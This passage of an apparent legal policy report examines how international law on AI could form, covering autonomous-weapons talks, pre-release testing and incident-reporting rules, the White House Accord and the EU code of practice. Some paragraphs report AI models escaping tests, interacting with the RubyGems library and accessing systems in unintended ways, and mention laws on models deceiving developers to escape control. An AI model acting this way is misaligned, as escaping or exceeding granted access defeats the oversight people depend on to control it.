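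That proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start in 2026. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Any one country can do this in Geneva because the convention's members decide by consensus.

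The General Assembly votes by majority, so its results look very different. There, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That support would not be enough to create a new customary rule if the countries developing the weapons reject the rule and act accordingly.

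Some norms for autonomous weapons are more settled. In 2019 the convention's members, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. An expert group could therefore set out what existing law forbids, much as the Tallinn experts did for hacking.

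For example, an army may not release a drone that attacks any vehicle moving at night, because the drone cannot tell an ambulance from a tank. Experts could codify that rule now. A drone that reliably attacks only enemy radar stations is a harder case. Existing law may well allow it even if no human approves each strike, but many supporters of a treaty want to require more human control. To codify a rule for such drones, experts would have to take a side in an argument that governments have just postponed until 2028.

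### Assessing models and reporting incidents

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a declaration that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The declaration gave developers of the most capable systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that encouraged governments to promote testing before deployment. The resolution covered only non-military AI, and diplomats don't usually use "encouraged" for a legal duty.

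Domestic law goes further. The table compares the EU's AI Act, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models), Chinese rules in force since 2023, and separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion |
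| Duty before release | Evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks | Large developers publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks | Carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm |
| Main concern | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Banned content, discrimination and public order |
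| Duty after a serious incident | Report it to the AI Office without undue delay | Report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report major cybersecurity incidents within hours |

Under European, Californian and Chinese rules, some developers are expected to assess a model before offering it to the public. But a Chinese company could pass its assessment by showing that its chatbot avoids banned political content, which would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. China's non-binding AI safety framework does cover weapons and loss of control, so its binding rules may move closer to the European and Californian ones. For now, drafters could describe assessment before release as a shared procedure, but the three sets of rules differ on which dangers it should cover.

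Even identical AI laws would not create customary international law without opinio juris, the belief that international law requires them. Nothing suggests that the EU, California or China wrote their AI rules out of such a belief.

Domestic laws can still start a custom. The United States began requiring environmental impact assessments for major federal projects in 1970, and many countries copied the idea. Over the next forty years, states also wrote a duty to assess cross-border risks into treaties and argued about it with their neighbours. The ICJ recognised that duty for industrial projects in 2010. A useful early sign of a custom on AI would be a government protesting that another country had broken the law by letting a company release an untested model.

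Incident reporting is easier to draft, because a rule can list the events and set a deadline. California's list includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. But these laws have companies report to their own regulator, which doesn't cover the international norm that one government would warn another.

A duty to warn other states about AI incidents has a good treaty precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. It took effect the following month. The Soviet Union had been slow to admit the accident, so its neighbours knew what they wanted the treaty to require. If experts drafted an AI version in advance, it could be ready when an AI incident created similar pressure for a treaty. It would complement the general duty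 to prevent harm abroad, which already gives some support for warnings.

### Outside evaluation and the White House Accord

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The EU's code of practice adds more detailed commitments. The US government has so far relied on agreements with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

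President Trump's executive order of 2 June led to a framework for federal reviews of frontier models. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) credits the order with building the structure that effective oversight would need, but criticises it for leaving participation voluntary. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

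Secrecy also weakens the framework as evidence of custom. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework and described the review process as confidential.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at least public. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

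- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should have announced a timetable for its technical controls and should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.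 By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These dates make it easier to check whether a company has followed the accord and hired somebody, but they are little help in judging the quality of the work. An "auditor or evaluator" might spend months inside a company testing unreleased models and reading internal records, or mainly review documents the company supplies. A codified norm would need to settle what access outsiders get, who pays them and who sees their findings. Under the four layers, the reports go to the company's board, so a regulator or a foreign government might learn nothing from them.

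### AI that improves itself or escapes control

Existing laws mention this danger but don't limit it directly. California law counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and the AI Act's introductory text refers to models that copy themselves. Developers may have to assess these risks, but neither law bans a specific kind of self-improvement. The White House Accord comes closer to a rule on escape, with a clause that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The clause followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had done roughly that.

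"AI that improves itself" is also a poor legal category. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for newer models, so a literal ban would cover ordinary work at every leading company. A narrower rule could require developers to get human approval before letting a model change its own training or copy itself to outside computers. That would be clearer, but governments have hardly begun to test such wording.

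Private drafters have shown that a precise text is possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed treaty would cover any cluster with computing power equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern by unanimous decision. The threshold is clear, but the text reflects what one organisation wants and will contribute nothing to customary international law until governments adopt something similar.

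### When does a company's promise become state practice?

A company's promise never becomes state practice by itself, because companies do not make customary law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans for managing severe AI risks. Natorski finds that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda at such meetings and in negotiating and carrying out the commitments, even though taking part can make companies look like co-authors of international rules.

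Governments' responses are what count. A law requiring a promised test and a fine for skipping it are both state practice, but a minister's praise for the test only shows support for a policy.

California's law is an intermediate case. A large developer must publish its own safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the company still writes much of the promise. The law is therefore practice in favour of a rule that developers must have a safety plan and follow it, but not of any particular test that a company happens to include.

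A law made by one US state can count as US practice, because the state's legislature is part of the United States for this purpose. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. When a country's authorities disagree, the country's practice as a whole carries less weight, as the ICJ's treatment of the Greek judgments on immunity suggests. The AI Act is stronger evidence in this respect, since it applies directly in all 27 EU countries.

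### Could a voluntary accord count as evidence of law?

The International Law Commission (ILC) is working on a related question under its topic on non-legally binding agreements. In 2026 it provisionally adopted the first five draft conclusions, with commentaries. Santalova, who assisted the ILC's Russian member during the session, explains the debates behind them in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*.

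The definition covers written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between a state and an international organisation. It excludes the White House Accord because the other parties are companies. ILC members wanted to keep private contracts out, and the Drafting Committee dropped a vaguer reference to commitments made "at the international level". The definition includes state agencies, so it would cover an agreement between two governments' AI testing institutes. It would also cover an agreement between California and a foreign province.

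Trump's signature is still an act of the United States, so lawyers could cite the accord as evidence of what his government thinks. But it is evidence against a legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, and the text says only that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. A government that believed international law already required outside audits would be unlikely to describe them this way. If Congress later made the four layers compulsory, the statute would be state practice, and the accord would help to explain its history.

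An agreement between governments could do more. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. If they put the protocol in writing, its status as a treaty would depend on whether both sides intended to be legally bound, whatever its title, under draft conclusion 4. Under draft conclusion 5, saying in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not. The drafters added "normally" because other clauses may contradict that statement, for example by setting up a procedure for legal disputes.

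A non-binding agreement can still refer to existing legal obligations without creating new ones, as two ILC members, from Viet Nam and China, pointed out. If the protocol said that both countries "recognise their obligation under international law" to stop terrorists from getting dangerous models, this would be evidence of opinio juris. If it said that they "intend to cooperate", it would mainly be evidence of a shared policy. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is closer to the second wording. It may also fall outside the ILC's definition, since each government issued its own account of the meeting and they signed no joint text.

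An agreement can also mix binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova describes two regional codes against piracy that are expressly non-binding except for a single provision, which covers mutual assistance in one code and consultations in the other. An AI accord could copy this structure, with voluntary testing standards and a binding duty to consult after an incident. The ILC's rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, had written that a binding provision automatically turns an agreement into a treaty, but he has promised to address these exceptions in the commentary.

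The ILC has not yet decided how non-binding agreements affect custom. Members mentioned that these agreements can help form custom, help interpret treaties, and serve as a step towards a treaty. They were more cautious about estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from abandoning a position another state has relied on. Forteau is due to propose conclusions on these effects in his next report. Governments will follow this closely, because many of them choose non-binding texts to avoid legal consequences. If the ILC gave such texts too much legal weight, officials might promise less.

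### Can custom form almost at once?

In 1965, eight years into the space age, the international lawyer Bin Cheng asked whether United Nations resolutions on outer space had created "instant" customary law. In December 1963 the General Assembly had unanimously declared that all states were free to explore space and that none could claim the Moon or any other part of it. The United States said these principles reflected the law as UN members accepted it.

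Cheng argued that custom requires only opinio juris, the belief that a rule is legally binding, and that practice is just evidence of that belief. If states clearly agree that a rule is law, it can become custom without years of conduct, and a General Assembly resolution can record their agreement. On this theory, governments could make customary rules for AI almost immediately.

The ILC rejected this view in its 2018 conclusions, which add that a resolution cannot create custom by itself but can provide evidence of it or help it develop. The history of space law does not show that practice is unnecessary either, because satellites had been passing over other countries since 1957 without protest from governments. This practice was short but public, and it involved both of the countries that were launching satellites at first. States then put the main principles into a treaty in 1967.

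AI lacks several of these advantages. Anyone with the right equipment could track a satellite, but most governments cannot see what happens during a training run in another country, so their silence about it is weak evidence that they accept it. The resolutions on AI also use weaker language than the 1963 declaration, which called its contents legal principles.

Cheng's theory would be most useful for nuclear launch decisions, where the rule is short and states only have to refrain from doing something. If every nuclear-armed state voted for a resolution declaring that international law requires a human decision, that requirement could count as law the same day under Cheng's theory. The ILC would still look for state practice, but it might not need much more than consistent public doctrine and no state claiming a right to automate the decision. The 2025 vote shows that the political agreement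 is missing, and neither theory of custom can substitute for it.

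## What have expert bodies already drafted for AI?

Independent experts have already written one detailed set of rules for advanced AI, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It took them just over nine months. The code is voluntary, but it spells out how to meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes binding, and most of the leading Western developers have signed it. Other bodies have produced broader or weaker texts. Experts wrote the first draft of a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Governments drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention themselves.

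The times in the table run roughly from when the drafters started work to when they or their parent body adopted a text.

| Text | Who chose the drafters | Time taken | Legal force | Who follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | The EU's AI Office | Just over 9 months | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | 21 companies have signed all of it and one has signed part |
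| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's Director-General, before governments took over | 20 months | Not binding | All 193 members adopted it, but each decides how to apply it |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Governments sent their own negotiators | 18 months | Binds states that ratify it | Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US, but signing alone does not bind them |
| UN model law on automated contracting (2024) | Governments sent their own negotiators | About 2 years | None until a legislature enacts it | Any country that enacts it |
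| International Law Association guidelines on AI | The association | 18 months so far | No text yet | Nobody yet |

### How the EU wrote its code

The AI Act set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models but left much of the detail for later. Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice on topics such as transparency and systemic risk, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The codes were due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

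The AI Office chose the drafters from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Thirteen served as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They ran four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included people from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders' organisations. Non-EU governments could send observers.

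The chairs wrote each draft, took comments and wrote the next one. Their first draft came out about six weeks after the opening meeting and received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second followed five weeks later. Participants had two to four weeks to comment in writing on each draft, whereas the ILC now gives governments sixteen months.

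| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Set out goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Reorganised the text around commitments, and separated systemic risks from a weaker category of other risks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Cut the text to 2 commitments for all providers and 16 for those with the most advanced models, and softened several duties |
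| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Split the text into three chapters, with 10 commitments on safety and security |

The chairs could merge several commitments into one, so a shorter list does not by itself mean weaker duties. In the final version, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

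The code appeared almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline, but many participants still found the pace too fast. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers to taking part. Small organisations often relied on one or two people to follow everything. Some participants had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

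### Did industry weaken the code?

The main evidence of industry influence comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl. Both groups oppose corporate lobbying, but they interviewed insiders and obtained confidential papers that companies had sent to governments.

The investigators found that AI companies had much better access to the chairs than other participants. Model providers could attend their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on. Campaigners got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when there was little time left to change anything. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but the investigators' sources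 said they never received them.

Google complained privately of the opposite, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be true, since the developers were a minority but had the most direct access.

Some changes in the text matched companies' requests. Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of systemic risks to the optional list, and the third draft moved it there. On copyright, an earlier draft required companies to investigate datasets they obtained from others. The third draft only required companies to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets.

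Companies got much of what they wanted, but this sequence doesn't show why the chairs agreed. One possible legal reason for the first change is that the AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and weaker systems can discriminate too. When the code came out, Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had watered it down.

Another complaint concerned the consultants hired to support the process. A group led by the French firm Wavestone organised meetings and, according to insiders, summarised some of the written comments for the drafters. Microsoft had named Wavestone a partner of the year in late 2024. Christoph Demmke, an expert on public administration, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically troubling. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate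 Europe Observatory took the matter to the EU's Ombudsman.

Besides their access, companies had influence because the code was voluntary and would achieve little if they refused to sign. Meta said it would not sign the second draft without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A campaigner told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without these signatures. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the text (Euronews (2025)). In June, as the chairs were finishing, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

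The chairs were therefore independent in that they did not work for the companies, but they still had to write something the companies would accept. Similarly, ILC members have to draft treaties that governments will consent to.

### Who signed it?

The code had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

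None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. The AI Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, as it does to Meta, but they have to show compliance in some other way. The code therefore covers most frontier developers, but few of those that publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### How a voluntary code gained legal effect

The code creates no new legal duties. Its introductory wording, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, describes it as guidance on "existing obligations under the AI Act". Its legal effect comes from how the Commission uses it.

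After the experts delivered the code, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's 27 governments, confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. A company that signs can then meet its duties under the Act by following the code. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This gives companies a practical reason to sign, because they know in advance what the regulator will check.

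The code also affects companies that did not sign it. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects each provider to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. If so, the regulator will compare Meta's practices with the experts' text even if Meta does not sign.

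Officials have also begun to interpret the code as if it were legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published only fifteen months after the code, examines Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. A company must assign four roles, one of which is to provide assurance that the others are working. The study interprets this requirement as lawyers would interpret a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the provision.

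Leaving the detail to experts can produce a text that is weaker than the law behind it. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain that position and how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code "general validity" across the EU (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

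The Commission's answer resembles the Sixth Committee's practice of not rewriting the ILC's final drafts. Both protect the experts' work from political editing. But the Sixth Committee can leave a flawed draft without legal force, whereas companies were already relying on the code when the Ombudswoman began her inquiry.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Act's duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement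 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked how providers protect their models from theft and other security threats, let outsiders test them, and monitor them after release. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions.

A company's signature on the code is limited evidence that the company follows it. OpenAI had signed the code, including its commitment to report serious incidents. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

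It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers reach when a model causes harm before release. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. A model that breaks out of a laboratory test may never have been put on the market. In October the EU was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that raised this question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

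By late November the Commission was still collecting information. It had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups urged the EU to use its full powers and build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

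The code should make enforcement easier because it includes definite steps, such as reassessing risks, that a regulator can check. A law that tells a company to "mitigate systemic risks" leaves more room for argument after an incident. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the regulator will penalise a company that skips these steps.

The EU has used the same method again for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which had more than 180 signatories by August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

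### UNESCO's recommendation and what states changed

In November 2019, UNESCO's members asked for a text on the ethics of AI, and in March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 experts to draft it. They had a version ready for public comment within a few months. Government representatives then took over the draft, negotiated it in April and June 2021, and adopted it that November.

The governments kept the experts' basic structure of values, principles and areas for policy, but changed the wording. The experts had listed "living in harmony and peace" among the values, and governments replaced it with "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Even small changes like this can matter, because a word like "harmony" can suggest to some governments that the state may suppress disagreement.

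UNESCO's recommendation on AI has the widest formal support of any expert-drafted text on the subject. China and Russia both accepted it, including its provision that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. The recommendation is not binding, and no regulator checks whether governments follow it. UNESCO asks governments to report on their progress and helps them assess their own laws and institutions. A government that accepts the recommendation but continues mass surveillance therefore risks little more than criticism.

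The recommendation is also of limited use for advanced AI. It was completed a year before the release of ChatGPT and was meant for a wide range of systems, so it has nothing comparable to the EU code's provisions on dangerous capabilities. But its general principles have stayed relevant without revision, while a more technical text from 2021 would probably have needed rewriting by now.

### The convention that governments wrote

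The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments from outside Europe, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the talks.

In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi argues that the EU and the United States largely shaped the treaty. About 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined the wider discussions, but the committee kept non-governmental organisations out of the drafting at Washington's request. The treaty exempts AI systems used for national security. Each state may choose whether to apply the treaty's provisions directly to private companies or take other measures. The United States and its non-European allies wanted this choice, and Javadi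 thinks the Americans might have left the talks if it had not been offered.

These exemptions leave much of what matters most for advanced AI outside the treaty. It does not cover military models, and a state could meet its duties on private developers through fairly weak measures. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

Negotiation among governments took two months less than UNESCO's process in this case, so it was not especially slow. The governments saved time by leaving out the hardest subjects and working mostly with like-minded partners. Javadi expects the UN to have more trouble, because its members disagree on more issues. He thinks it could adopt an ambitious treaty that the United States, China and many European countries decline to join.

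### Contracts made by machines, and the International Law Association

Most bodies that harmonise private law have not yet published rules for AI. An exception is the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), whose members are states. In 2024 it adopted a model law on automated contracting, which national legislatures can copy or adapt. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it without human involvement. This would help the seller if one company's AI agent ordered parts from another company's agent and the buyer later refused to pay. The model law does not address the safety of AI models.

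The International Law Association's committee on AI and technology law plans to produce "actionable guidelines and model instruments", according to the Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jon Truby of the National University of Singapore chairs the committee.

The committee had five sub-committees but no finished text by August 2026, fifteen months after the association approved it. The sub-committees cover global norms and comparative regulation, human rights, accountability across borders, AI in particular areas of law, and sustainability. They presented their ongoing work and future plans at a public session in Vienna, according to the Centre for International Law's *ILA Biennial Conference 2026 Vienna*. Many of the participants had other jobs as professors, practising lawyers or diplomats. No sub-committee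 is devoted specifically to the safety of the most capable models, although the one on accountability could take it up.

This pace is normal for a learned society, and the committee has until 2029. But no government or court has asked for its text by a particular date, and no company has a legal reason to comment on it.

### Experts who assess evidence

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which appeared in February 2026. They do not draft rules, and they deliberately make no policy recommendations.

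The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments in an annual report. The panel may not prescribe what governments should do. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity, and the General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation.

Separating evidence from rules makes agreement easier. A Chinese and an American expert may accept the same test results on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, even if their governments want different laws. The separation also protects scientists from being accused of choosing facts to suit a rule. It is incomplete, since Bengio also helped write the EU code.

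These assessments could still have legal consequences. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ relied on the UN climate panel's reports for the science. Reports on AI could likewise help show that a risk was foreseeable under the ILC's articles on transboundary harm. A government would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a cyberattack by an AI model if a UN panel had warned of that danger a year earlier. In the EU, a scientific panel on AI can already formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the office can then investigate.

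### Why was the EU code so quick?

The AI Act, the statute behind the code, had already settled which companies it covered and broadly what they had to do, so the chairs only had to work out the details. The Act also gave the chairs a deadline. Companies would face binding duties in August 2025 whether or not the code was ready, so they had reason to comment promptly and to want a clear text. If the experts had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

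The AI Office, the regulator that had appointed the chairs and arranged their meetings, also needed something to enforce. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the code within weeks, whereas the ILC has to send its drafts to the General Assembly, which may postpone a decision for decades.

The statute behind the EU code explains the code's influence better than the speed of its drafting. UNESCO's experts produced a first draft in a few months without any such law. Governments could then adopt their text without having to do much to implement it, whereas a company that ignores the EU code may have to defend itself to a regulator that can fine it.

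The nine months that thirteen experts took to finish the code also leave out the time it took to create the statute that enabled their work. Experts helped shape the statute too. *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (Burri, 2022) traces several duties in the Commission's original proposal, such as those on biased data and transparency, to ethical principles that engineers, researchers and campaigners had been writing since about 2015. In 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy, then asked a group of experts for guidelines on trustworthy AI. It based its April 2021 proposal for the Act partly on their work. Burri concludes that ethical norms passed directly into domestic law and largely bypassed international law. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about six years after the strategy.

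## Could expert drafting be made quick enough for advanced AI?

Experts could probably write a usable text on one narrow AI question in one to three years, compared with the eight years the ILC spent on general principles of law. To work that fast, they would have to give up some of the consultation that makes courts and governments trust ILC drafts. Even a quickly written text would go out of date, so it also matters how easily governments could update it. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests that updating need not be hard. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical, and the new limits normally bind all of them a little over six months later.

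### Six ways to save time

The table gives rough estimates of the time each of six possible changes could save on an ordinary eight-year ILC topic. These savings can't be added together, because several of the changes remove the same steps.

| Change | Precedent | Time it might save | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow topic, with a working group to draft it | Crimes against diplomats (one session in 1972) | Up to 7 years | Leaves related questions open |
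| A study group instead of draft articles | Sea-level rise (7 years) | About 1 year | Gives governments no text to adopt as a treaty |
| Drafting outside the ILC | First Tallinn Manual (3 years), EU code (9 months) | 5 to 7 years | Less authority with governments and courts |
| Lawyers and AI researchers drafting together | EU code | Hard to estimate | Conflicts of interest |
| Publishing drafts for use before they are final | Necessity article, which the ICJ applied 4 years early | 3 years or more | Courts may rely on wording that later changes |
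| Scheduled revision | Montreal Protocol | None on the first text, possibly years on later ones | Reopens old compromises |

Some of these ideas date back at least to 1980–1982, when governments sent the United Nations their views on how to improve treaty-making, including the ILC's part in it. The United Kingdom said that some topics were so broad that it was hardly surprising the ILC had needed many years to draft articles on only part of them. The United States pointed out that the ILC had finished its draft on crimes against diplomats in one session. A committee of government representatives had spent three sessions on a hostage-taking treaty and still had not quite finished.

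Both subjects were narrow, so narrowness alone does not explain the difference. The working group and the existing law both helped. Ushakov, a member of the International Law Commission, noted at a 1972 meeting that customary law had protected diplomats for centuries. A text on warning other states about AI incidents would have less existing law to build on. It would also not help with testing models. A series of narrow texts might also define the same term differently.

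A quick draft does not speed up ratification either. Governments took longer to ratify the diplomats treaty than the ILC and the Assembly had taken to write it. The Assembly approved the treaty in December 1973, but it came into force only in February 1977, according to UIA's *Crimes against Internationally Protected Persons* (1988).

The ILC could also spend more time each year on an urgent topic. The United States suggested working groups that would meet for two or three weeks between sessions, and special rapporteurs who would work full-time. The ILC had a little over a week for each topic in 2026, so the extra meetings would roughly triple the time for one topic. The Netherlands objected that fewer members would attend, which would make the meetings less representative. West Germany warned that time pressure could lower the quality that gives the drafts their authority. Money is a more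 immediate problem, since the UN has recently struggled to pay even for the ordinary session.

Calling the project a study would save little drafting time, since the sea-level study took about as long as recent sets of conclusions. Most of the saving comes afterwards, because governments do not have to negotiate a treaty. Daugirdas (2014), in *The International Law Commission Reinvents Itself?*, considers the ILC's move to non-binding texts promising but argues that the ILC must also change how it works, in particular by finding ways to get comments from people outside governments. For AI, these would include developers and independent testers, who would probably notice an unworkable definition sooner than a foreign ministry would.

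Experts can start much sooner outside the ILC. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn project, is now working with Sean Watts to lead a manual project on how international law applies to AI in warfare. The project is expected to run into 2027, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026). The subject suits an expert manual because military lawyers already have a large body of law to apply and want a practical guide to it. A private group that proposed a new duty to test civilian models would have no such body of law to rely on.

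AI researchers could help from the start, whoever does the drafting. In the consultation of 1980 to 1982, Argentina and Cuba were willing to let outsiders serve as special rapporteurs on highly technical subjects, while Australia and West Germany wanted only ILC members in the role. The United Kingdom suggested, as a compromise, that outside experts prepare preliminary studies for the rapporteur. The British approach would work for AI if the researchers also saw each draft. An engineer might explain in an afternoon why a definition would fail, when lawyers working alone might learn this from written comments several years later.

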